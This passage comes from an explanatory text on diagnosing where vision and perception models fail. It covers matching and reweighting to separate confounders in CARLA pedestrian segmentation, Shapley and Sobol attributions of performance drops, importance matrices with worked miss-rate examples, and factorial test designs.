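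They then compared the two worst characters, 9 and 23, with the four best. The table shows how much higher the better character's average IoU was than the worse one's.

| Better character | Gap to 9, all pedestrians | Gap to 9, matched | Gap to 23, all pedestrians | Gap to 23, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.163 | 0.009 | 0.183 | 0.222 |
| 8 | 0.156 | 0.051 | 0.176 | 0.238 |
| 24 | 0.174 | 0.023 | 0.193 | 0.221 |
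| 26 | 0.183 | −0.027 | 0.203 | 0.240 |

Most of the gap disappears for character 9. Its pedestrians were apparently in harder situations, and the model outlines other characters about equally badly in similar situations. Generating more images of character 9 would probably help little, and the training data already contained about as many images of it as of characters 4 and 24.

For character 23, the gap grows, because its pedestrians seem to have been in slightly easier situations than the others, which hid part of the weakness. Gannamaneni and colleagues suggest that more images of this character could help, since the training data had only half as many of it as of character 26. This guess is reasonable, but matching cannot confirm it. Character 8 did well with far fewer images than character 9, so a shortage of images alone does not always cause poor results. To test the guess, one could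 retrain one copy of the model with extra images of character 23 and another with the same number of extra images of other characters.

Among pedestrians with character 4, those the method matched to pedestrians with character 9 had an average IoU of 0.41, while those left unmatched averaged 0.60. The matching did not use IoU, so this difference supports the idea that character 9 tends to appear in situations that are hard for any character.

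The comparison with character 8 also narrows the search. Pedestrians with character 9 that resembled those with character 8 averaged 0.51, and the rest averaged 0.39. An evaluator could check whether the lower-scoring group shares a property, such as great distance or heavy occlusion. Gannamaneni and colleagues stopped here, so the cause of character 9's poor results remains unknown.

### Where matching can mislead

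Matching can only balance recorded factors, and the five features here describe little more than geometry. Character 23 might wear clothes that blend into the town's walls, or might often stand in the shade. Either would leave a gap after matching, although only the clothes belong to the character.

Matching can also remove a real effect. Pixel count and box area depend partly on a character's build. If character 9 were a child, the method would tend to pair it with adults who were farther away or more hidden, and much of the measured disadvantage of being small would disappear. Gannamaneni and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity with dogs. A classifier might do badly on one breed because the breed is small, or because a different camera took most of its pictures. Matching on size and camera would close the gap in both cases, but the remedy is more pictures of small dogs if size is the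 cause, and more pictures from that camera if the camera is.

The distance measure gives every feature equal weight, whatever its effect on performance. The study excluded boxes larger than 100,000 pixels. If the largest remaining box was close to that limit, boxes of 500 and 5,000 pixels would be less than 0.05 apart, despite the tenfold difference in size. A pair would also fall within the cut-off of 0.2 if one person was 20 percentage points more visible than the other, or 20 metres farther away when the recorded distances ran from 0 to 100 metres. Some confounding could therefore remain within the pairs. A stricter cut-off would reduce it but discard more pairs, so an evaluator should try several cut-offs and check whether the gap stays about the same.

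The study also left out every pedestrian the model missed completely (an IoU of 0), which is a more serious problem for safety. If the model found character 4 in 90% of cases and character 9 in only 70%, but outlined both with an IoU of 0.6 when it found them, the averages would be 0.54 and 0.42 with misses counted as 0. Without the misses, both averages would be 0.6 and the gap would vanish. The result for character 9 therefore describes how well the model outlines people it has at least partly found, and does not show that the model finds character 9 as often as the others.

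The researchers also appear to have measured IoU on the training images, so the gaps might differ on new ones. The matched results apply only where the two slices overlap. Character 8 had far fewer pedestrians than character 9, so the comparison left out most of character 9's pedestrians.

### Regression, reweighting and lack of overlap

Regression adjustment uses all the pedestrians instead of selected pairs. An evaluator fits an equation such as

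IoU = *a* + *b* × (1 if character 9, otherwise 0) + *c* × distance + *d* × visible share

and reads *b* as the difference between the characters at the same distance and visibility. This makes better use of small datasets and easily provides a margin of error, but the shape of the equation has to be right.

Reweighting doesn't require choosing an equation of this kind. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) use it to compare prediction models across groups of people in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They point out that even the best possible model usually performs unequally when the groups' circumstances differ. Their method reweights the whole population to resemble one group on a chosen factor, then compares the result with that group's actual performance. In the backpack example, 75% of people with backpacks are far away.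 Reweighting the whole population to match that mix of distances gives a predicted miss rate of 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 5 = 23.75%. This is exactly the rate for people with backpacks, so distance explains the whole gap.

The methods can give completely different results when the groups do not overlap. Suppose everyone in a red coat stands 40 metres away and everyone else stands at 10 or 20 metres. The detector misses 5% of people at the two shorter distances and 30% at 40 metres, whatever they wear.

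- Matching finds no similar pairs and returns no result.
- A straight-line regression estimates that distance has no effect, because the miss rate is the same at 10 and 20 metres, and attributes all 25 points to the coat.
- Reweighting everyone to a distance of 40 metres leaves only the people in red coats. It compares them with themselves and finds no gap, and it would do so even if the coat were the true cause.

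Only matching reveals that two slices barely overlap. Pfohl and colleagues found in simulations that when groups barely overlapped, reweighting on all the recorded features removed the gap between them, regardless of the simulated cause. An evaluator should therefore check how far two slices overlap before adjusting anything.

Real driving data have this problem too. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) recorded whether a camera detector, a lidar detector, both or neither found each of about 400,000 objects. They trained a model to predict this outcome from the object's properties and measured how much each property contributed to the predictions. A standard analysis would include impossible cases, such as a pedestrian 45 metres away returning as many lidar points as a nearby truck. Cao and colleagues therefore compared objects only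 within the same distance band.

| Objects compared | Most important property |
|---|---|
| All | number of lidar points |
| 0–10 m | number of lidar points |
| 10–30 m | category of object |
| 30–50 m | volume of object |
| Beyond 50 m | distance |

Distance ranked second across all objects but only fourth among those within 10 metres. Much of its overall importance reflects the contrast between near and far objects, which matters little to an engineer trying to prevent misses close to the car. Grouping objects into distance bands does not remove all confounding, because the data don't record the weather or lighting for each object.

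### Changing the factor directly

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by changing one factor and keeping the rest of the scene the same. In CARLA, they could replace character 9 with character 4 at the same spot and run the segmentation model again. Gannamaneni and colleagues thought creating new scenes for a large analysis would take too many resources, even in a simulator. But researchers could use a small sample of swaps to check whether matching had given the right answer. If the differences in IoU had a standard deviation of 0.3, 400 swaps would give a standard error of 0.015, which is small enough to tell a gap of 0.16 from one of 0.01.

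This approach also suits weather and lighting. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) keeps labelled road scenes fixed while varying weather and lighting together.

Image editing extends the idea to photographs. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested five detectors on 131,885 altered versions of 4,952 photographs. In some versions they moved, shrank or rotated one object and filled the hole it left with matching background. When the object moved, the detectors kept on average 94% of their average precision on the original photographs. They kept 81% when it shrank and 57% when it rotated. Position therefore mattered much less than orientation in this test. But even a simple edit can change more than one thing. For example, moving a car up the picture without shrinking it makes it look like a larger car farther away.

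When Zlotnikov and colleagues put objects on new natural backgrounds, the number of missed objects rose by between 90% and 227%, depending on the detector. The pasting could have caused some of that increase, so they tried other ways of blending the objects in, and the pattern remained. They also sorted the objects in unedited photographs by how often that kind of object appears in that kind of scene. Average precision was 23–35% lower for the least typical fifth than for the middle fifth, and it also fell somewhat for the most typical fifth. Precision rose and fell the same way in the edited photographs. Confounding could affect the unedited photographs and pasting faults could affect the edited ones, but neither problem affects both, so the agreement between them is fairly strong evidence that the background matters.

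Generative models make image editing easier but less predictable. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) therefore requires each edit to change the target region enough and the rest of the image very little.

In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) used an image-generating model to create 5,453 aerial pictures with different scenes, seasons and weather. They trained three vehicle detectors on each of three real datasets and tested all nine resulting detectors on these pictures. All nine did poorly on city scenes, and seven did poorly on industrial scenes. Adding real training images of the weak scene types improved eight of the nine, by up to 13 points of average precision, whereas adding the same number of images from other datasets often made the detectors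 worse.

This supports collecting data for the weak scenes but doesn't show what makes them hard. A generated city may differ from a generated desert in the number of cars as well as the background. The researchers also measured the gains on generated images, and one of the comparison datasets contained no aerial images, so the contrast with untargeted data may be exaggerated.

Each method that works from recorded data has its own assumptions, but all of them require that, once the relevant features are balanced, nothing else that affects performance influences which group an object belongs to. *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (2026) sets out this requirement for comparisons within a subgroup. For the CARLA characters, the choice of character would have to be effectively random among pedestrians with the same recorded features.

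| Method | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Matching | The data record every confounder, and close partners exist |
| Regression | The data record every confounder, and the equation has the right shape |
| Reweighting | The data record every confounder, and the groups overlap |
| Editing or simulation | The change affects only the intended factor, and the model responds to the new image as it would to a real one |

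### Dividing a drop between several causes

A change of setting can change several factors at once. In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) studied a model that outlines brain lesions in patients with multiple sclerosis. At a new hospital, the model may score lower because the scanner differs or because the local experts outline lesions differently.

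The researchers first draw a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. They then reweight the original cases to estimate the score if only the scanner or only the experts had changed. Finally, they divide the drop using *Shapley values*, which average each cause's contribution over every order in which the changes could have occurred. If a new scanner alone would cost 4 points, new experts alone 6, and both together 14, the shares are

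scanner = (4 + (14 − 6)) / 2 = 6

experts = (6 + (14 − 4)) / 2 = 8

The shares add up to the full 14 points, but the two causes have a 4-point interaction on the additive scale. The calculation splits those 4 points equally between the causes, so the interaction cannot be seen from the shares alone.

Gordaliza and colleagues used data from 53 patients, four hospitals and seven experts. They measured performance with the Dice score, which rates the overlap between two outlines from 0 to 100%. When they tested the model against different experts, they attributed an average loss of 7.4 points to the experts and 1.6 to the scanner. When they tested it on a different hospital's images, they attributed 6.5 points to the scanner and 2.6 to the experts. They attributed more of the loss to the expected cause in both tests, but the results varied so much that every standard deviation exceeded its average.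 They suspect that some confounding remained, perhaps because different experts had labelled different cases, and recommend testing the method on artificial data with known causes.

The answer also depends on the graph. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) likewise starts from a graph that it assumes is correct. *ShapShift* (2026) describes an alternative that only needs the features to be divided into two sets. This requires less from the evaluator but still relies on judgement.

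Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show how a wrong assumption can distort estimates of a model's performance. Their model predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. Customers' recorded activity can fall because they listen less or because a database fault replaces it with zeros. The researchers simulated both causes and tried to estimate the model's F1 score without new labels. The table shows the average error of each estimate.

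| True cause | Assume the score is unchanged | Assume customers changed | Assume the records changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Correcting for the wrong cause gave worse estimates than making no correction, and so did correcting for either cause alone when both were present. The same problem could arise in a camera system, where a rise in dark images might come from more driving at night or from a fault in the camera's exposure. It might not be possible to tell which from the images alone, but the time of day and the camera's settings would probably show it.

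## Importance matrices

Shapley values can divide a performance drop between a new scanner and new experts, but they hide the interaction between the two. An *importance matrix* shows this interaction separately. It has one row and one column for each factor, with each factor's own importance on the diagonal and each pair's interaction in the off-diagonal entries.

*Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (Inglis, Parnell and Hurley, 2021) draws importance matrices as heat maps, so a factor with little importance of its own can still stand out if it interacts strongly with another. The diagonal can hold any measure of importance, and the other cells can hold any measure of interaction. A similar-looking heat map in *Model Interpretation* (2018) shows the variances of estimated effects. Because the term "importance matrix" covers several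 calculations, two evaluators can produce quite different matrices for the same detector.

The earlier invented miss rates for occlusion (O), low contrast (C) and edge location (L) show how different:

| Factors present | none | O | C | L | OC | OL | CL | OCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate (%) | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 40 | 14 | 10 | 48 |

The simplest matrix measures effects relative to good conditions, with as few factors changed as possible. Its diagonal holds the separate effects of O, C and L, which are 6, 4 and 2 points. The other cells hold the pair interactions on the added scale, which are 26 points for OC, 2 for OL and 0 for CL.

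### Averages and shares of variance

An evaluator can instead put the main effects on the diagonal: 21 points for occlusion, 18 for low contrast and 4 for edge location. The other cells then hold each pair's interaction, averaged over both levels of the third factor: 28 points for OC, 4 for OL and 2 for CL.

*Functional ANOVA* (ANOVA is short for analysis of variance) turns such averages into shares of a total. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) traces the general version to work by Wassily Hoeffding in 1948. It writes every miss rate as a sum of parts:

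miss rate = overall average + O part + C part + L part + OC part + OL part + CL part + OCL part

The overall average miss rate is 17.5%. Occluded pedestrians average 28%, so the O part is +10.5 points for them and −10.5 for everyone else. Similarly, the C part is +9 for low-contrast pedestrians and −9 for everyone else. Pedestrians who are both occluded and low in contrast average 44% across the two locations, which leaves an OC part of 44 − 17.5 − 10.5 − 9 = 7 points.

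If the factors are independent, the variances of the parts add up to the total variance. In squared percentage points, and in the same order as above, that gives

245.75 = 110.25 + 81 + 4 + 49 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25

Dividing each variance by the total gives the *Sobol indices*. Sobol' (1990), in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*, proved the decomposition and proposed a way to estimate the indices by random sampling. They fill the matrix like this:

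| | O | C | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 44.9% | 19.9% | 0.4% |
| C | | 33.0% | 0.1% |
| L | | | 1.6% |

The remaining 0.1% belongs to the three-way interaction.

The diagonal holds *first-order* indices, which count only a factor's own part. A factor's *total* index adds up every part that involves it. It is 65% for occlusion, 53% for low contrast and 2% for edge location. These add up to more than 100% because the OC part counts towards both occlusion and low contrast. *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) explains that a large gap between a factor's two indices indicates strong interactions, and that a factor with a low total index is unimportant and can stay at a default value.

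An evaluator can calculate the total index without working out all the parts. Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, shows that it depends on how much the result changes when one factor gets a new random level and the rest stay the same:

total index = half the average squared change / total variance

Redrawing the occlusion level at random leaves it unchanged half the time. Otherwise, the miss rate changes by 6, 8, 32 or 38 points, depending on contrast and location. The average squared change, including the draws that change nothing, is 321. Half of that is 160.5, which is 65% of 245.75.

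The same paper warns against ranking by first-order indices when they add up to much less than 1. Its example is two chemical elements that matter mainly through the compounds they form together. The earlier example of dark and light clothing is an extreme case, because clothing and background each have a first-order index of zero and their interaction accounts for 100% of the variance.

Sobol indices are easy to overinterpret. The 45% for occlusion is a share of the variation between the eight groups, and does not explain why the detector misses one pedestrian and finds another in the same group. The variance across individual hits and misses is 1,444 squared points, of which all three factors together explain only 17%.

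The shares also depend on how common each level is. If occlusion affected one pedestrian in ten instead of one in two, the share for contrast would fall from 33% to 16%, and the share for the OC interaction would rise from 20% to 25%. The interaction would then outrank contrast, although the detector would be the same.

### Friedman's H-statistic

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, introduced a measure that compares a pair's interaction with the pair's own joint effect:

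H² = variance of the pair's interaction part / variance of the pair's joint effect

For occlusion and contrast, H² is 49 / (110.25 + 81 + 49) = 0.20, so H is 0.45. H is 0.09 for OL and 0.05 for CL.

H's denominator leaves out every other factor, so a pair that hardly matters can score highly. Suppose hat colour and shoe colour each shift a model's predicted miss rate up or down by 0.1 points, and their interaction does the same. H is then √(1/3) = 0.58, higher than for occlusion and contrast. Friedman and Popescu warn that H tests whether an interaction is present and does not necessarily reflect how much it matters. They suggest dividing by the total variance to measure importance. For the invented table, this gives 49 / 245.75 = 20%, the same as the Sobol index.

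Inglis and colleagues demonstrated the problem by generating 1,000 observations from a formula with one true interaction and five irrelevant variables, then fitting a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. H indicated the true interaction but also many strong interactions among the irrelevant variables. These false interactions disappeared when the researchers left out the denominator and used the square root of the numerator. For OC, OL and CL, that square root would be 7, 1 and 0.5 points.

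H has no sign because it squares the interaction, and Sobol indices have no sign either. A pair of factors that partly cancel each other can therefore score as high as a pair that make each other worse.

### Shapley values and the Shapley interaction index

Shapley (1953), in *A Value for n-Person Games*, worked out a way to divide what a group of players earns together. To apply it here, the evaluator chooses a starting point and an end point, such as good conditions (4%) and all three factors at once (48%), and shares out the rise of 44 points. The factors can appear in six different orders. Occlusion comes first in two of them and adds 6 points. It comes last in two others and adds 38. It adds 32 after contrast alone and 8 after location alone, so

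Shapley value of O = (6 + 6 + 32 + 8 + 38 + 38) / 6 = 21.3

The values for C and L are 18.3 and 4.3, and the three add up to 44.

Splitting each interaction equally among its factors gives the same numbers. Occlusion gets all 6 points of its separate effect, half of the 26 points for OC, half of the 2 for OL, and a third of the 4 for the three-way interaction.

To measure the interactions themselves, Grabisch and Roubens (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, set out the *Shapley interaction index*. For a pair, it averages the interaction on the added scale over the possible combinations of other factors already present. With three factors there are only two cases to average for each pair, without the third factor and with it:

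index for OC = (26 + 30) / 2 = 28

The indices for OL and CL are 4 and 2. With more factors, the index gives different weights to combinations of different sizes. For any number of factors, it equals the pair's own interaction, plus half of every three-way interaction that contains the pair, plus a third of every four-way one, and so on.

Putting Shapley values on the diagonal and these indices elsewhere counts the interactions twice, since the Shapley values already include them. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, avoid this by putting half of each pair's index in each of its two cells. The diagonal holds what is left of the factor's Shapley value:

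| | O | C | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 5.3 | 14 | 2 |
| C | 14 | 3.3 | 1 |
| L | 2 | 1 | 1.3 |

Each row now adds up to a Shapley value, and the nine cells add up to 44. Their software applies this method to single predictions, so an engineer could use it to explain why a model predicts that a particular pedestrian will be missed.

### Which question each matrix answers

| Matrix | O, C, L | OC, OL, CL | Question |
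|---|---|---|---|
| One change at a time | 6, 4, 2 points | 26, 2, 0 points | What does each factor or pair add in otherwise good conditions? |
| Averages | 21, 18, 4 points | 28, 4, 2 points | What does it add on average over all the conditions tested? |
| Sobol indices | 45, 33, 1.6% | 20, 0.4, 0.1% | How much of the difference between conditions does it account for? |
| H-statistic | none | 0.45, 0.09, 0.05 | How large is a pair's interaction compared with its joint effect? |
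| Shapley | 21.3, 18.3, 4.3 points | 28, 4, 2 points | How should the rise from 4% to 48% be shared out? |

Every matrix with a diagonal ranks occlusion first and edge location last, but the ratio of their importance varies. Occlusion is only three times as important as location when each acts alone, because that comparison leaves out the OC interaction. It is about five times as important on average, and 28 times as important by Sobol index, because the index uses variance, which squares the effects.

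Main effects and Shapley values are close because both average the same four increases. The main effect weights each increase by a quarter. For occlusion, the Shapley value gives a third each to the increases where it acts alone or joins both other factors, and a sixth each to the two where it joins only one. The Banzhaf value, an alternative that Grabisch and Roubens also extend to interactions, uses equal weights and so gives 21, 18 and 4, which add up to 43, one point less than the rise.

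None of the matrices directly predicts how much a repair would lower the miss rate. In a scene with all three problems, moving the van that hides a pedestrian would lower it from 48% to 10%, a drop of 38 points, which is almost twice occlusion's share of the rise. With three factors, an evaluator can read this drop from the original table and hardly needs a matrix. With the 21 factors of Bayzidi and colleagues, a table with two levels per factor would have more than two million columns, while a matrix would have 210 pairs.

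### Estimating a matrix from recorded data

Nobody can fill two million columns with real pedestrians, so evaluators estimate the matrix through a second model that predicts the detector's failures:

1. Make a list with one row per pedestrian, giving the level of each factor and whether the detector found the person.
2. Fit a model that predicts the probability of a miss from the factors, and check its predictions on pedestrians left out of the fitting.
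3. For the diagonal, shuffle one factor's values among the pedestrians and measure how much worse the predictions become. This is *permutation importance*, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001.
4. For the other cells, set every pedestrian to "occluded, low contrast", leave the other factors as recorded and average the predictions. Do the same for the other three combinations of the two factors, and calculate the interaction from the four averages.

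Step 4 calculates *partial dependence*. In the invented example, with equal groups and an accurate model, the four averages would be 5% with neither factor, 12% with occlusion alone, 9% with low contrast alone and 44% with both.

For yes-or-no outcomes, Inglis and colleagues calculate partial dependence and H from the logarithm of the odds, so their matrix would show interactions on the log-odds scale.

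The resulting matrix describes the second model, and the detector only as far as that model predicts the detector's failures. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) notes that no linear model can represent certain interactions, so a linear model's matrix would show none of them, however strong they were. More flexible models can also produce different matrices. *vivid* (2022), which describes software for drawing these matrices, reports that a random forest and a gradient boosting model (another combination of decision trees) fitted to the same housing data had different strongest interactions.

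High accuracy alone does not show that the second model is good. Inglis and colleagues predicted cervical cancer from 858 medical records with 93% accuracy, but their model gave most patients a low probability of cancer, including those known to have it. The model's matrix showed a strong interaction between the number of sexual partners and the number of past infections, and the researchers warned that someone choosing variables by importance alone might wrongly discard both. But when they plotted the predictions for this pair, the surface was flat, with no evidence of an interaction. A model of a good detector could fail in the same way by predicting that the detector will find every pedestrian.

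A better check is whether allowing interactions improves predictions on new data. Friedman and Popescu generated 5,000 observations with 100 variables, of which eight mattered. A linear model had 69% of the error of always guessing the median, a model with curved but separate effects had 61%, and a model with interactions had 49%. If adding interactions had not reduced the error, there would have been little reason to believe the data contained them. Evaluators should also compare predicted and observed miss rates within groups, since even a perfect model of the factors cannot predict every individual miss.

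### Correlated factors and rare combinations

When factors are correlated, shuffling one of them can create unrealistic combinations. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) cites data in which shuffling produces retired children and people who left high school before they were born. In pedestrian data, it could pair a distance of 60 metres with a bounding box 500 pixels tall. The second model was not trained on such cases, so its predictions for them are unreliable. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) uses simulations with known answers to argue that shuffling is misleading when a flexible model is fitted to correlated factors. The 2026 paper limits the shuffling to more realistic values and identifies the important variables much more reliably.

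Partial dependence has the same weakness, because it also sets factors to values that may never occur together. Correlation between factors can even create false interactions. Suppose the miss rate rises with the square of distance, and how small the person looks follows distance almost exactly. Distance × distance and distance × smallness then fit the data about equally well, and the model may end up with the second. Friedman and Popescu note that even a highly accurate model can contain false interactions like this. When Inglis and colleagues gave two variables with purely separate effects a correlation of about 0.92, their matrix showed a moderate interaction between them, even without the troublesome denominator.

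Variance shares also lose their meaning when the inputs are correlated. Owen and Prieur (2016) explain in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* that the parts of the usual decomposition then no longer add up to the total variance. A generalised version can give a factor negative importance, which would rank it below a factor that has no effect. It also cannot handle combinations of inputs that never occur.

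Owen and Prieur recommend dividing the variance with Shapley values instead, computed from the variance that each set of factors explains. These shares are never negative and are defined even when some combinations of factors are missing. When the factors are independent, each factor's share lies between its first-order and total Sobol indices. For the invented detector, the shares are 55% for occlusion, 43% for low contrast and 2% for edge location.

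The price is that a harmless factor can receive credit. In the earlier backpack example, only distance affected the miss rate, but its correlation with backpacks was 0.5. The formula for one active and one inactive factor gives

share of the inactive factor = correlation² / 2 = 12.5%

An eighth of the explained variance is attributed to backpacks. That attribution is reasonable for someone who wants to predict misses and knows only who has a backpack, but an engineer looking for causes should not act on it.

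Rare combinations cause a simpler problem. If the data contain no pedestrians who are both occluded and low in contrast, a model with separate effects predicts a 14% miss rate for them, and the matrix shows no interaction where the true one is 26 points. Even with ten such pedestrians and 1,000 in each of the other three groups, the standard error of the interaction is about 16 points, so the 95% interval runs roughly from −4 to 56 points. Adding more fully visible pedestrians would barely reduce the standard error, whereas 400 pedestrians with both problems would reduce it to about 3 points.

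### How certain is the ranking?

Suppose an evaluator has tested 100 pedestrians in each of the eight groups. The standard error of each main effect is 2.4 points. The effect of occlusion is 3 points larger than that of low contrast, but the 95% margin of error on that difference is 6 points, so the evaluator can't tell which factor ranks first. Both rank clearly above edge location. The evaluator should report that occlusion and low contrast share ranks 1 and 2 and that edge location is third. The evaluator would need about 400 pedestrians per group for a 3-point difference to exceed its margin of error.

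The averaged interactions are harder to measure precisely, with standard errors of 4.9 points. The 28-point interaction for OC is well beyond chance, but the true interactions for OL and CL, estimated at 4 and 2 points, could easily be zero.

*Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) develops this kind of report for importance scores. It gives each factor a range of possible ranks, allows ties, and makes the ranges wide enough to hold for all factors at once. This last requirement matters because, on the diagonal of a 21-factor matrix alone, there are 210 pairs of factors to compare, and about ten would look significantly different at the 5% level even if all the factors were equally important.

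If the matrix comes from a fitted model, the evaluator can *bootstrap* it to see how much the ranks vary. This involves drawing a new sample of pedestrians from the old one, with repeats allowed, then refitting the model and recalculating the ranks, a few hundred times over. Resampling whole recordings is safer because video frames of the same person are not independent.

Friedman and Popescu use artificial data to find out how large H can become by chance. They first fit a model without interactions. They then draw a new yes-or-no outcome for each case from that model's predicted probability, refit the full model to these outcomes and recalculate H. Repeating this gives the values of H to expect when there are no interactions. An observed H should count as evidence of an interaction only if it exceeds nearly all of these values.

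Shapley values have another source of error because software often estimates them from a sample of the possible orders of the factors instead of trying them all. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) provides tests of whether the top-ranked factors would keep their places if the sampling continued. A ranking that passes such a test can still change with new pedestrians, because sampling more orders doesn't make up for a small test set.

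### Attributing a drop between two datasets

An evaluator can also use the Shapley calculation to find out why a detector does worse in a new city than in its original test. In this case, it divides the drop in performance among changes in the data. Suppose 10% of pedestrians in the original test are occluded and 20% have low contrast, compared with 30% and 50% in the new city. Assume also that the factors are independent and that no pedestrians stand at the image edge.

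| What changes | Miss rate (%) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.92 | |
| Occlusion only | 8.16 | 2.24 |
| Contrast only | 7.90 | 1.98 |
| Both | 11.70 | 5.78 |

The two separate rises leave 1.56 points unexplained. Adding half of this to each rise attributes 3.02 points to the change in occlusion and 2.76 to the change in contrast.

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) estimates the middle rows by reweighting the original data. For the row where only occlusion changes, each occluded pedestrian counts 0.3 / 0.1 = 3 times and each visible one 0.7 / 0.9 ≈ 0.78 times. Reweighting requires every condition in the new city to occur in the original test too. The researchers also assume that they know which variables influence which, and that the data record all of them.

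The researchers tested the method on a model that predicts whether patients in intensive care will die. They trained the model on data from hospitals in the Midwestern United States and applied it to 250 patients in the South. They had removed many older patients from the Midwestern data, so they knew that age was part of the problem. The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this increase, or 29.5%, to the change in age. Retraining the model with more older Midwestern patients reduced the drop in performance by 36.6%, and worked better than adding the 250 southern patients to the training data.

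That result supports the advice but cannot confirm the 29.5%, because nobody knows the true share for age. An experiment with portraits tests more strictly whether the method finds the right causes. Zhang and colleagues generated faces with nine attributes, such as glasses and lipstick, and changed how often one to six of them occurred. A classifier then predicted each person's gender. With one change, the attribute with the largest Shapley value matched the changed one 100% of the time; the match was 72% with two changes and 85–93% with three to six. Random guessing would achieve 11% for one change but 67% for six, so the result for one change is the most impressive. Some of the errors may be harmless, since an attribute that does not affect accuracy should not be ranked as a cause, even if its frequency changed.

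This kind of attribution ranks factors by how much they contribute to a change in performance, not by how dangerous they are. If occlusion caused most of the misses in both cities but was equally common in each, its share of the drop would be zero.

### Reference points, equal splits and hidden triples

The results of these measures depend on the starting point. Adding occlusion to good conditions raises the miss rate by 6 points, while removing it from the worst conditions lowers it by 38. Shapley values avoid this conflict because swapping the start and the end only reverses their signs, as Zhang and colleagues prove for their version. But they still depend on which two conditions the evaluator compares. If the starting point is a low-contrast scene with a miss rate of 8%, occlusion's share of the rise to 48% is 35 points instead of 21.3.

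*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) identifies a related problem in fitted models. Moving an effect from an interaction into the main effects, or back, can leave every prediction unchanged, so two matrices that seem to contradict each other can describe the same model. The paper resolves this by specifying the distribution of the data and counting as interaction only what no smaller set of factors can explain. Either a reference point or a distribution is acceptable, but a matrix can't be interpreted unless one is specified.

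The equal split can also be challenged. Its defenders point out that Shapley values are the only shares that satisfy four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable factors get equal shares, a factor that adds nothing gets nothing, and when two outcomes are added together, each factor's share is the sum of its shares in the two. Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 people to divide a 60-point rise in disease risk between a fever and a cough, where the risk was high only when both were present, and an equal split was the most popular answer.

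The convention's popularity shows that it is natural, but not that it suits an engineer's needs. If a road is always dark and the city can only move the parked vans, the relevant figure is the whole effect of occlusion in the dark. Counting only half of the interaction would understate what moving the vans could achieve.

The most serious objection for safety testing is that a matrix has no cell for a combination of three factors. Suppose another detector misses 48% of pedestrians when all three factors are present and 4% in each of the other seven groups. No single factor or pair raises the miss rate. Yet the Shapley interaction index is 22 points for every pair, and all three diagonal entries in the matrix of Lundberg and colleagues are −7.3 points, as if each factor alone helped the detector. Sobol indices attribute 43% of the variance to single factors, 43% to pairs and only 14% to the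 three-way interaction, which causes all the extra misses.

Evaluators can calculate a three-way version of each measure, although 21 factors have 1,330 triples and most of them will have little data. An easier check is to add up the Sobol′ indices for single factors and pairs. The total should be nearly 100%, and any shortfall comes from larger combinations. It is 99.9% for the original detector and 86% for the one that fails only on triples. Evaluators can treat the 14% gap as a warning, but they have to test the combinations and look at the results to learn that seven of the eight miss rates are identical.

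## Factorial experiments

Recorded data often contain too few examples of the combinations an evaluator most needs to check. A simulator can create as many as needed, but the evaluator still has to decide which conditions to run.

The simplest plan starts from good conditions and changes one factor at a time. For the invented detector, it tests four of the eight conditions: none (4% missed), occlusion (O, 10%), low contrast (C, 8%) and edge location (L, 6%). Adding the separate increases to the 4% baseline predicts a miss rate of 14% for OC and 16% for all three factors, but the true rates are 40% and 48%. Testing more pedestrians would not correct the prediction, because no pedestrian in this plan has two problems at once. The four results would be the same even if the detector missed every pedestrian who was both occluded and low in contrast.

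*BEHAVIOR Vision Suite* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested object detectors and segmentation models on 1,372 short videos of simulated rooms. Each video varies only one factor: the lighting, the visible share of an object, the camera's zoom or pitch, or how far something such as a cabinet door is open. The videos can therefore show how dim light or a half-hidden object affects a model's performance, but not how the two affect it together.

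Adding one condition in which every factor changes at once would at least show that the prediction is wrong. For the invented detector, the evaluator would see 48% instead of the predicted 16%, but could not tell which factors caused the gap.

*Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) tested six robot-control models this way in 400 starting situations. It altered the camera, lighting, starting position, sensor, movements and wording of the instruction, first separately and then all together. When all six changes were mild, 75% of the failures of one model, VLA-JEPA, occurred in situations that it had handled under each change alone. In other situations, a model failed under at least one single change but succeeded under all six. Up to 34.5% of situations showed one of these two reversals, depending on the model and the severity of the changes. The study covers only eight of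 the 64 possible combinations (no changes, each change alone and all six together), so it cannot show which changes have to coincide to cause a failure.

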